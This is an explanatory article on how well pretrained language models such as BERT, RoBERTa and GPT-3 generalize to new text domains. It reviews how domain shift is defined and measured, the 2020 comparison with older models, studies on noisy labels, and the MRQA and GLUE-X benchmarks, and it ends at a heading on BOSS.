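# Out-of-domain generalization of pretrained language models across text domains and tasks

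## What counts as out of domain for a language model

A language model is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is, such as the next word in a sentence or a word that fills a gap. Developers first train it on a very large and general body of text, a stage called pretraining. They or their users then adapt it to a task, usually with data from one domain (texts that share a source, topic, genre or style), and apply it to texts from another. Out-of-domain (OOD) generalization is the adapted model's ability to still perform the task well on texts from the new domain.

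A company might want to sort tweets into positive and negative when it has no labelled tweets, but has several thousand film reviews with ratings. Whether a classifier trained on the reviews will work on the tweets depends on the two kinds of text, the model, and how the company adapts it.

### From pretraining to a working classifier

The company could start from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and adjusted the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make it better at recovering the originals from the text on both sides. This stage needs no human labels because the text supplies the answers.

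Next, the company fine-tunes BERT. It adds a small output layer that turns BERT's representation of a text into two probabilities, one for "positive" and one for "negative". It then runs the labelled film reviews, but no tweets, through the network and updates all the weights to make the right label more probable. Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues could repeat any of their fine-tuning results within an hour on one specialised processor.

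Larger models can also be applied to a task without changing their weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it this way. For in-context learning, the company would write a prompt with some film reviews, each followed by its label, and put a tweet at the end. The model's continuation of the text is its answer. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 solved examples, as many as fitted into the prompt. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the tweet.

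Brown and colleagues also gave a reason to expect prompting to generalize better than fine-tuning. A large model fine-tuned on narrow data has ample capacity to learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in those data but not in general, such as the name of a widely disliked director in film reviews. Prompting does not change the weights, so the model is less likely to rely on such cues unless they are also common in the pretraining text. Brown and colleagues did not test this argument by fine-tuning GPT-3 for comparison.

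### The model families

Robustness studies often compare BERT and related models with older designs. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models covering the main families.

The simplest way to represent a text is as a bag of words, which records the words in it and ignores their order. "Not good, just long" and "good, not just long" get the same representation. Word vectors, such as word2vec and GloVe, replace each word with a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it, so "film" and "movie" get similar lists. A classifier can average the vectors of a text, but this also ignores word order.

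Two kinds of neural network keep some information about word order. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the text one word at a time and updates a running summary. Learned gates control how much of the old summary it keeps at each step. A convolutional network, or ConvNet, slides small filters across neighbouring words and can detect a phrase like "waste of time" wherever it occurs.

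A transformer represents each word as a weighted mixture of the representations of other words, near or far, and repeats this over many layers. BERT-style transformers use the words on both sides, while GPT-3 uses only those to the left. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million weights. RoBERTa, a closely related model, was pretrained on more data than BERT.

The older models also used pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 3 billion for BERT. But GloVe provides only the vectors for single words, and the LSTM or ConvNet on top is trained from scratch, whereas nearly all of BERT is pretrained. Comparing BERT with an LSTM therefore varies both the architecture and how much of the network is pretrained.

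### Three tasks and how researchers score them

Sentiment analysis is the task of identifying the attitude a text expresses. For example, "A waste of a good cast" would have the label "negative". The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the model labels correctly. Two common datasets contain film reviews. SST-2 has short sentences by professional critics, and IMDb has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. In other datasets, the labels are ratings from one to five stars.

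Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are some animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), and "Pets are sitting" contradicts it. A hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick near a boy could be true or false, so its label is "neutral". Models are again scored on accuracy. Much of the data comes from paid annotators. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that annotators for the MultiNLI dataset read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

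In extractive question answering, the model gets a passage and a question and must pick out the span of the passage that answers the question. The best-known dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

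This task has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted words that are in the reference and recall R is the share of reference words that are in the prediction. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model picks "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Precision is 1, recall is 2/4 (ignoring "the"), and F1 is about 67%. People also disagree about where an answer starts and ends. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%.

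Performance losses on different tasks are hard to compare because chance scores differ between tasks. Guessing yields 50% accuracy when there are two equally common labels, while choosing a random span on SQuAD yields about 1% exact match.

### What a domain is

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each pairing of a text X with a correct output Y. Film reviews and tweets are different domains if P_film(X,Y) ≠ P_tweet(X,Y). Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, define a domain more narrowly, as a space of possible texts together with P(X), the distribution of the texts alone. They treat the link from text to output as part of the task. The joint definition fits practice better, since a new source of text often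 changes both the distribution of texts and their link to outputs, and a single test score does not separate the two changes.

Neither definition sets a boundary between domains. Researchers never observe P(X,Y), only a sample, and they tend to call whatever dataset they have a domain. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), Plank called the term overloaded because it can refer to topic, genre, style, medium or the demographics of the writers. Ramponi and Plank ask whether Twitter is one domain or several. They also note that the Penn Treebank, which the field has long treated as the standard example of newspaper text, contains reviews and some prose.

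Human readers also disagree about domains. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had annotators assign about 9,100 English sentences to one of 11 genres, with three people judging each sentence. Agreement on genre, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five sentences. All three annotators took "Is that all that's left?" for conversation, though it came from fiction. Agreement on ten broad topics was about 0.52 whether annotators saw one sentence or five. So a domain label describes a collection better than it describes any one sentence in it, and two studies that both report "cross-domain" results may differ greatly in how far their test text is from their training text.

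### Changes in the text and changes in the label

The joint distribution factors as P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either factor can change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to classify studies.

Covariate shift occurs when only P(X) changes. Tweets are short, full of hashtags and misspellings, and rarely summarise a plot, but "loved every minute" is positive in a tweet just as in a review. The correct rule for labelling sentiment stays the same, but the model has to apply it to unfamiliar text.

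If P(Y|X) changes, the same text needs a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. On Twitter, slang may cause the change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes speakers adopting a negative word for something good, as happened with "sick". In NLI, the label can depend on the annotation convention. Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) explains that the pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they need not. Annotators of that dataset, SNLI, were told to assume a single event. According to *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018), older inference datasets did not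 make this assumption and would count the pair as neutral. A model that applies one convention perfectly to data labeled under the other will therefore be marked wrong on such pairs.

Under covariate shift, one rule could be right in both domains, so an error is a failure of the model. When the same text has different labels in the two domains, no rule based on the text alone can be right in both, and Hupkes and colleagues observe that it is then unclear what good generalization would mean. Telling the model which domain it is in, for instance in the prompt, can remove the conflict. Most studies assume covariate shift, though Hupkes and colleagues concede that a change of domain may alter some labels unnoticed.

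Papers use the names of these shifts inconsistently. Hupkes and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "label shift", while Ramponi and Plank use that term for a change in P(Y), such as a larger share of complaints among tweets than among reviews, so "concept shift" is the safer name for a change in P(Y|X).

### The source drop

The usual measure of lost performance is the source drop, which is the score on the training domain minus the score on the new domain. If the company's classifier gets 90% of held-out film reviews right and 75% of tweets, the source drop is 15 points. It can be negative if the tweets are easier. The weakness of this measure is that tweets might be harder for any model, including one trained on tweets. The target drop addresses this by using a model trained on tweets as its reference.

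For in-context learning, Calderon and colleagues treat the solved examples in the prompt as the training domain, so a model that gets film reviews in its prompt and then labels tweets has a source drop. A zero-shot model has no adaptation data and therefore no source drop in this sense, and its test data can be compared only with its pretraining data.

### Out of domain relative to what?

A test set can be out of domain relative to a model's fine-tuning data but in domain relative to its pretraining data. This is the case when BERT is fine-tuned on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, and tested on SQuAD, whose passages come from prominent Wikipedia articles. About three quarters of BERT's pretraining text was English Wikipedia, so BERT had very probably trained on some version of those passages, though not on the questions, which paid workers wrote for SQuAD. If BERT is instead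 fine-tuned on SQuAD and tested on NewsQA, the test text is out of domain relative to both the fine-tuning and pretraining data, because BERT's pretraining corpus had no newspaper component. Both experiments would be listed as "cross-domain" in a table, even though they test different things.

The company's tweets are out of domain for BERT relative to both its pretraining data and the film reviews. For a model pretrained on a broad crawl of the web, they are out of domain only relative to the film reviews, because the pretraining data probably contain many tweets, if only as quotations in news stories and blogs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), broad pretraining makes many target domains less unfamiliar, but it can also make a model look robust merely because the benchmark resembles the pretraining data.

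Whether that resemblance is a problem depends on what the result is for. The company only needs correct labels, so it benefits if pretraining has covered the kind of text the model will process. But the resemblance weakens a researcher's claim that the model carries a skill over to unfamiliar text. Contamination, where the test items themselves are in the training data, is worse for both, because the score may then be a poor guide to performance on new items of any kind.

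Few studies have checked how their test data relate to the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 generalization experiments from 449 papers and found that most examined a shift between the training or fine-tuning data and the test data. They used "assumed shift" for experiments that claimed to test generalization without establishing how the test data related to the training data. The share of such experiments had grown over the preceding years, mostly through tests of models straight after pretraining. They suspect this is because pretraining corpora are large and many are not public. Yang and colleagues concluded that the field has to redefine "out of distribution" for large models.

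Some recent work avoids the problem by controlling pretraining. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) takes a small model trained from scratch on short stories that GPT-4 wrote, which should contain essentially no typing errors, and adds such errors to the test text. The shift is real by construction, but the setting is a toy one. Research on how to mix pretraining data defines shift relative to the pretraining domains. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) uses "out-of-distribution" only for test domains that do not overlap with the pretraining domains or that differ substantially from them in source, format, language or style. An "OOD accuracy" from this research therefore measures something different from one in a fine-tuning study.

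### Study designs and what they can answer

The simplest design is to train several models on one domain and test them all on another, which shows whose performance drops least. Combining results from many pairs of datasets shows whether the ranking holds more widely. Also training models on the target domain helps to show whether a drop comes from the change of domain or from a harder test. MultiNLI allows such a comparison because its test data covers ten genres and its training data only five. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) goes further by testing models across separately collected datasets.

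Diagnostic test sets, in which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, can show whether a model relies on that shortcut, but not how often this would cause errors on ordinary text. Other researchers collect new test data in the format of an existing dataset. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) does this for SQuAD, with New York Times articles among its sources. Comparing many models' scores on the old and new sets can show whether in-domain accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. The amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds this prediction is called its effective robustness.

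Comparisons of large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones help people choose which to use, but they do not isolate the effect of prompting, because the models also differ in size and pretraining. To isolate that effect, researchers prompt and fine-tune the same model. Other tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction for a kind of task absent from its training.

All of these designs can leave the pretraining data unexamined. If the data are open, researchers can search them for test items; otherwise, they can test models on text written after the data were collected. Studies in hospitals, on online platforms and in other working settings have much less of this control, but they measure how much performance drops where people use the models.

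## Pretrained transformers compared with earlier models on the same shifts

Later papers on whether pretraining makes models robust often start from a 2020 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained earlier models and pretrained transformers on one domain and tested them on another. They concluded that pretrained transformers lose substantially less performance. Their tables support this for some shifts, but for others the earlier models did about as well or are missing from the tables.

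### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Most of the shifts come from splitting one dataset by its metadata. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product type, MultiNLI by genre, and the news-reading dataset ReCoRD by outlet (CNN or the Daily Mail). They also split STS-B, in which people rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, into image captions, video captions, news headlines and news paraphrases. For film reviews, they paired two separate datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, and trained on each in turn. "In-domain" here refers to the labelled data for the task, not to the pretraining text.

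The older models were a bag-of-words model, six models that each combined word2vec or GloVe word vectors using an average, an LSTM or a ConvNet, and a question-answering system built on GloVe. The five pretrained transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant with fewer weights) and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT). Task training included no data from the new domain.

The table gives some of the results, with the in-domain score before the out-of-domain score. Sentiment scores are accuracies. Similarity scores are correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, where 0 means no relation.

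| Training domain → test domain | word2vec LSTM | word2vec ConvNet | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines → news paraphrases | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Sentiment: IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
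| Sentiment: SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Sentiment: American → Italian restaurants | 88.0 → 86.4 | 89.6 → 89.4 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 93.0 → 91.8 |

The gaps between pretrained and earlier models are widest in sentence similarity. Between the two kinds of caption, the LSTM lost half its correlation and RoBERTa lost nothing. Pretraining may not fully explain this difference, because the older models turned each sentence into a vector separately and then compared the two vectors, whereas BERT's standard fine-tuning procedure puts both sentences into the network together, so it can match words across them. From headlines to news paraphrases, though, RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and BERT Large lost 24.7.

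The word2vec LSTM's result on the film reviews understates how well the older models generalized. It lost 26 points from IMDb to SST-2, while the same LSTM with GloVe vectors lost 11 and the word2vec ConvNet lost 8. The ConvNet is the most useful comparison for BERT Base because the two scored within a point of each other on IMDb. On SST-2, BERT Base scored 4.6 points higher, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the contrast between the LSTM and RoBERTa suggests.

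When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, BERT Base lost 4.4 points of accuracy and a ConvNet with GloVe vectors lost 3.8. BERT Base still scored higher on IMDb, at 87.5% against 81.0%, so it would be the better choice of classifier despite its larger drop.

The size of the drop also varies between studies. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned a smaller version of RoBERTa on IMDb, and its accuracy fell 6.3 points, from 95.5% on IMDb to 89.2% on SST-2. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar drop of 6.1 points for a plain average of GloVe vectors, which started from only 83.5%.

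### Where the advantage is small or untested

On Yelp, the stronger older models barely dropped. Averaged over all twelve pairs of cuisines, the word2vec LSTM and BERT Base each lost about 0.8 points, and RoBERTa lost 0.9. The simplest models lost more, 2.5 points for the bag of words and 3.9 for averaged GloVe vectors. But because the LSTM lost less than a point, the shift is too mild to show that transformers are more robust than LSTMs.

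The published table for MultiNLI contains only transformers, and the accuracy of all four changed by less than two points when they were trained on telephone conversations and tested on letters or face-to-face conversations. Without an older model for comparison, it is unclear whether pretraining produced this stability or the genres are simply similar for this task. Similarity is a plausible explanation because the annotators followed the same instructions for all genres. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when Arora and colleagues moved from SNLI to MultiNLI, which were collected separately.

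The Amazon results cover only BERT Base. It generalized well between men's, women's and baby clothing, but poorly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music. The ReCoRD results include one older system, and the scores depend mainly on which outlet's articles are in the test set. The evidence that pretrained transformers lose less performance than earlier models under these shifts therefore comes from sentence similarity and one pair of film-review datasets.

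### Recognising unfamiliar text

When a model cannot handle a text, its low confidence might still indicate that the text is unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the models on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, then mixed its test sentences with text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and image captions. They flagged a text as coming from another source when confidence in the predicted label was low. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the texts from other sources and measured what percentage of the film review sentences were wrongly flagged. Flagging texts at random would give a rate of 95%.

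The older models had average false alarm rates between 63.1% and 92.2%, and the pretrained ones between 30.5% and 43.0%. On newsgroup posts about motorcycles, space and computer hardware, the bag-of-words model's rate reached 100%. Pretraining clearly helped, but more pretraining data did not reliably help further. Among the pretrained models, RoBERTa had the highest average rate and BERT Large the lowest, although the two scored nearly the same on a measure that covers all thresholds.

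These foreign texts were not reviews. Arora and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the task stays the same and only the domain changes. They used AUROC, the probability that a foreign text gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one (50% is chance). With RoBERTa trained on SST-2, confidence gave an AUROC of 66.2% for IMDb and 57.5% for Yelp. The classifier had good reason to be confident, because it labelled 92.0% and 94.4% of those reviews correctly, but a user still cannot rely on confidence to reveal a change of domain. A separate language model, trained on SST-2 text and used to measure how improbable each new text was, distinguished the same pairs almost perfectly (97.9% and 98.7%).

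The pretrained network's representations also contain information about a text's domain, and fine-tuning removes much of it. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured how far a text's representation in RoBERTa lay from those of IMDb reviews. A threshold that accepted 95% of IMDb reviews also accepted 0.4% of SST-2 sentences before fine-tuning and 61.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on IMDb. Their explanation is that pretraining clusters texts by domain, while fine-tuning rearranges them by label, so texts from other domains end up among the positive and negative reviews.

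### Why pretraining might help

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the simplest explanation, that pretrained models are better at the task everywhere, because higher accuracy does not reliably shrink the gap between domains. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019), which they cite, suggests that the gap itself can be misleading. Fried, Kitaev and Klein added BERT to parsers, programs that work out the phrase structure of a sentence. Without BERT, a parser trained on the Wall Street Journal had an F1 of 91.5 on the newspaper and 80.3 on biomedical text, a drop of 11.2 points. With BERT, the scores were 95.7 and 87.8, a drop of 8.0. The BERT parser looks more robust when the drop is measured in points, but BERT removed 49.7% of the errors on the newspaper and only 37.8% on the biomedical text. Across their English test sets, BERT did not generally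 remove a larger share of errors out of domain than in domain.

The same calculation gives mixed results for the film reviews. From IMDb to SST-2, replacing the word2vec ConvNet with BERT Base removes about 9% of the errors in domain and 27% out of domain, so part of the gain is specific to the new domain. From SST-2 to IMDb, it removes about 45% in domain and 34% out of domain, so higher general accuracy is enough to explain the out-of-domain gain.

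Another explanation is the amount and variety of pretraining text. RoBERTa usually lost less performance than BERT Large and was pretrained on roughly ten times as much text, but its developers also changed the training procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe's vectors were trained on far more text than BERT, yet the GloVe models were less robust. The number of tokens therefore cannot be the sole cause, but it may still matter, because GloVe's text shaped only the word vectors and not the layers above them.

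Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, kept the model design fixed and varied only the pretraining data, using versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version on training sets of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare models at the same in-domain score. More pretraining data raised average out-of-domain scores in sentiment analysis and NLI. In extractive question answering it made no difference on average, although it helped on some test sets, such as one of biomedical questions.

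Increasing model size also had mixed effects on robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. Liu and colleagues compared five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, again at equal in-domain scores. Larger models were more robust on average in sentiment analysis, but hardly more robust in NLI or question answering. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger models did worse than expected from their in-domain scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater length of the IMDb reviews, which larger models were no better at handling.

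Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, appeared to reduce robustness. The evidence from Hendrycks and colleagues is mixed, since DistilBERT gained about half a point on average when it moved between Yelp cuisines. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, found a clearer loss. DistilBERT was 1.9 points worse than BERT Base on MultiNLI but 8.6 points worse on HANS, a diagnostic test set where it scored 51.2% and guessing yields 50%. Two models of the same size made without distillation scored only 51.6% and 52.2% on HANS, so most of the loss there seems to come from the smaller network rather than from imitation.

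The remaining possible explanation is the pretraining task itself, predicting hidden words. Hendrycks and colleagues point to computer vision, where training without human labels has improved robustness, but the analogy may not hold. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) reports preliminary tests on wildlife photographs in which models trained on captioned web images were no more robust than models trained on conventionally labelled images with the same in-domain score.

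More direct evidence exists for text, though it concerns accuracy rather than robustness. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained networks only on the text of the task's own training set, then fine-tuned them on the same examples with labels. For many datasets, this matched or beat pretraining on books and Wikipedia, with 10 to 500 times less text. On MultiNLI, a small network reached 65.5% accuracy without pretraining, 78.4% with pretraining on MultiNLI's own sentences, and 82.3% with the standard corpus. Much of the benefit of pretraining can therefore come from the objective, without any outside text. Krishna and colleagues did not test these classifiers on the same task in a new domain, which would be needed to separate the two explanations for robustness.

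One proposed mechanism is that pretraining helps a model learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, as *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found. This mechanism cannot help if the training data contain no such examples.

### Noisy labels

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested ten of the same models and appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained the models on SST-2 and IMDb after randomly flipping a share of the training labels between positive and negative, and left the evaluation labels unchanged. With 30% of the training labels flipped, their figures fell from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs and from 94.3% to 80.4% for transformers.

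This experiment measures how much damage bad labels do, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes on cheap annotations. It involves no new domain, so it does not contradict the results on domain shift.

Its group figures match the score of the best model in each group at each noise level, so the transformer figures compare RoBERTa's score on clean labels with BERT Base's score on noisy ones. RoBERTa's accuracy at 30% noise is 69.75% in one table and 88.65% in another, which lists maximum accuracies. RoBERTa lost 6 points and remained more accurate than every older model if the higher figure is right, but lost about 25 points and fell behind both LSTMs if the lower one is.

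The robustness score that Mishra and colleagues propose is also a problem. It divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy, so a model whose accuracy stays flat scores well, however low that accuracy is. The highest-scoring model was a sum of word2vec vectors, whose maximum accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.5% at 30% noise. The paper gives a reason to check labels before fine-tuning a transformer, but its figures are too inconsistent to show that older models handle noise better.

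### Comparisons since then

All of these models are now outdated. RoBERTa, the largest in the 2020 comparison, has 355 million weights, about one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3, and current systems are far more capable than either. But developers still fine-tune small transformers when they need a cheap classifier, and a few recent studies have repeated the comparison with that use in mind.

Some results partly agree with the 2020 findings. *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026) trained classifiers to find discussions of software design in posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, then tested them on other kinds of developer text. Transformers did better than older classifiers on the other text, but their performance still declined noticeably.

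Results on exam questions were less favourable to pretrained transformers. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) used five datasets of questions labelled by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering to creating, training on each in turn and testing on the other four. On average, F1 (which ranges from 0 to 1) fell by 0.25 for a linear classifier on weighted word counts and by 0.28 for fine-tuned BERT. BERT still scored higher in 15 of the 20 transfers, and four of the other five used the smallest dataset, with only 126 questions, for training. *BloomNet* (2021) had found a similar pattern for course learning outcomes labelled with the same categories, where transformers and older models all dropped by about 20%.

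Inconsistent labels may explain why pretraining did not reduce the drop in these two studies. Faraji and colleagues stress that instructors apply the scale differently, so the same question can have different labels in different datasets. Pretraining can help a model process unfamiliar wording, but it cannot help it determine which instructor's convention applies.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a company report on Polish safety filters, also found only a narrow gap between a fine-tuned transformer and logistic regression on weighted word counts. On out-of-domain prompts, the transformer's F1, averaged over five categories of harmful content, was 0.496, against 0.462 for the simpler model. The test set has only 520 prompts, 97% of which concern crime, so a difference of 0.034 means little. The choice of pretrained model mattered more. In earlier runs on the same prompts,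 with decision thresholds tuned on the test set, four pretrained transformers scored between 0.158 and 0.601.

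## Benchmarks assembled from existing datasets

The 2020 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues and the studies that followed it each used a few pairs of datasets, and the size of the drop in performance depended heavily on the pair. To get more general results, other researchers gathered many public datasets for the same task into one benchmark. They trained a model on one or more of them and tested it on the others without further training.

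Assembling a benchmark from existing datasets requires little new annotation because the texts already have labels. But the datasets differ in format and labels, so the benchmark's builders have to convert them, as well as choose which ones to include. These choices can change the measured drop in out-of-domain performance more than the choice of model does.

### MRQA 2019

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in extractive question answering, for which the organisers converted 18 datasets to the format of SQuAD. Ten teams trained systems on the same six datasets, which contain about 517,000 questions and include SQuAD, NewsQA, trivia questions and real Google searches. Another six datasets were only for testing, but the teams received some questions from each to check their systems during development. The organisers kept the last six test datasets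 secret. The twelve test datasets include biomedical abstracts, film plots, children's stories and lecture transcripts.

Several datasets had multiple-choice questions, which did not fit the format, so Fisch and colleagues removed the options and kept only the questions whose correct answer appeared in the passage. They acknowledge that without the options, a question may have more than one correct answer. A system could therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to the new domain.

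Their baseline, BERT Large fine-tuned on all six training datasets, averaged 76.3 F1 on held-out questions from those datasets and 61.8 on the twelve test datasets. The winning system, Baidu's D-Net, scored 84.1 and 72.5. It beat the baseline by 10.7 points out of domain, and its score dropped less between the two settings, by 11.6 points compared with 14.5. As with the BERT parsers, though, the comparison changes when improvement is measured as the share of errors removed. D-Net closed about 33% of the baseline's distance from a perfect F1 in domain and 28% out of domain, so its lead on the new datasets seems to come from being better at question answering in general.

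Most of the gain came from newer pretrained models. D-Net combined two of them, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0. Among the teams that described their systems, those using XLNet scored 69.0 to 72.5 out of domain, while systems built on BERT Large, including the baseline, scored 61.8 to 66.1. Fisch and colleagues conclude that replacing BERT with XLNet was enough for a significant gain.

The secret datasets tested whether teams had tuned their systems to the development questions. D-Net beat the baseline by 11.5 points on the datasets with development questions and by 10.0 on the secret ones, so little of its lead can have come from such tuning.

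Fisch and colleagues also tested whether a little data from the new domain could make up for a weaker model. For each of the six datasets with development questions, they trained BERT Large further on those questions (674 to 2,948 per dataset) and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Its average F1 rose by 4.6 points to about 62. D-Net, which had not been trained on these datasets, averaged 68.9 and still scored higher on five of the six. The exception was a dataset of template questions about a limited number of relations, such as where a person studied.

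The difference between training and test data is less clear in this benchmark. Four of the twelve test datasets use passages from Wikipedia, as do three of the six training datasets, so those four test new questions on a familiar kind of text. The kind of question can evidently matter at least as much as the source of the passage, since D-Net had an F1 of 61.5 on DROP, whose questions require reasoning about quantities in Wikipedia passages, and 75.3 on questions that experts wrote about biomedical research.

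### GLUE-X

GLUE is a collection of English classification tasks on which more than 20 models had beaten the human baseline by 2022. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training data for eight GLUE tasks and tested models on 15 datasets from other sources. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained transformers on each task. The best was ELECTRA-large, a BERT-style model pretrained to spot words that another network has replaced.

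| Task and training data | New test data | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart reviews | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| NLI (MultiNLI) | Other MultiNLI genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 |
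| Paraphrase (QQP) | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | School exam questions | 74.3 | 37.9 |

ELECTRA-large's average score fell from 89.2 in-domain to 74.6 out-of-domain, a drop of 14.6 points. Yang and colleagues report this as a 16.3% decline because they divide the drop by the in-domain score. Their headline figure, an average decline of about 20% across the models, is also a relative decline.

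The acceptability task has a large effect on these averages. Its training data consist of sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. For the new test, Yang and colleagues took fill-in-the-blank questions from high-school English exams and inserted either the right answer or a wrong one. One unacceptable example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." This is wrong partly because the reply contradicts itself, which is a slightly different problem from a single sentence being badly formed. The meaning of the label may therefore have changed along with the text. If this task is excluded, ELECTRA-large's average falls from 91.3 on the original tests to 79.9 on the new ones, a drop of 12.5%.

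Yang and colleagues also recruited people with English degrees or doctorates from English-speaking countries to label 1,000 items from each new dataset. Like the models, these people saw examples only from the original domain, but they saw a few rather than thousands. The paper lists their average score as 81.3 in the introduction and 80.1 in the main results because the human scores for three tasks were still being revised; the later scores average 81.3. By either figure, people did better overall than any of the fine-tuned models. ELECTRA-large was more accurate than people on sentiment (94.7% against 92.4%) and scored slightly higher on sentence similarity, but it trailed them by 21 points on the exam questions, its largest deficit.

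People's average accuracy also fell on the new datasets, by about 8% from 87.1 on the original test data. This was roughly half of ELECTRA-large's decline. Since these were educated readers who knew the task, some of the models' decline probably comes from harder texts or less consistent labels.

The kind of pretrained model mattered more than its size, though no model was best on every task. Performance fell by 17.0%, 18.5% and 18.6% for three versions of T5, a transformer that generates its answers as text, although the largest had twelve times as many weights as the smallest. ALBERT-base, with 12 million weights, averaged 65.3 out of domain, and BERT Large, with 335 million, averaged 65.8.

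### How BOSS chose its datasets

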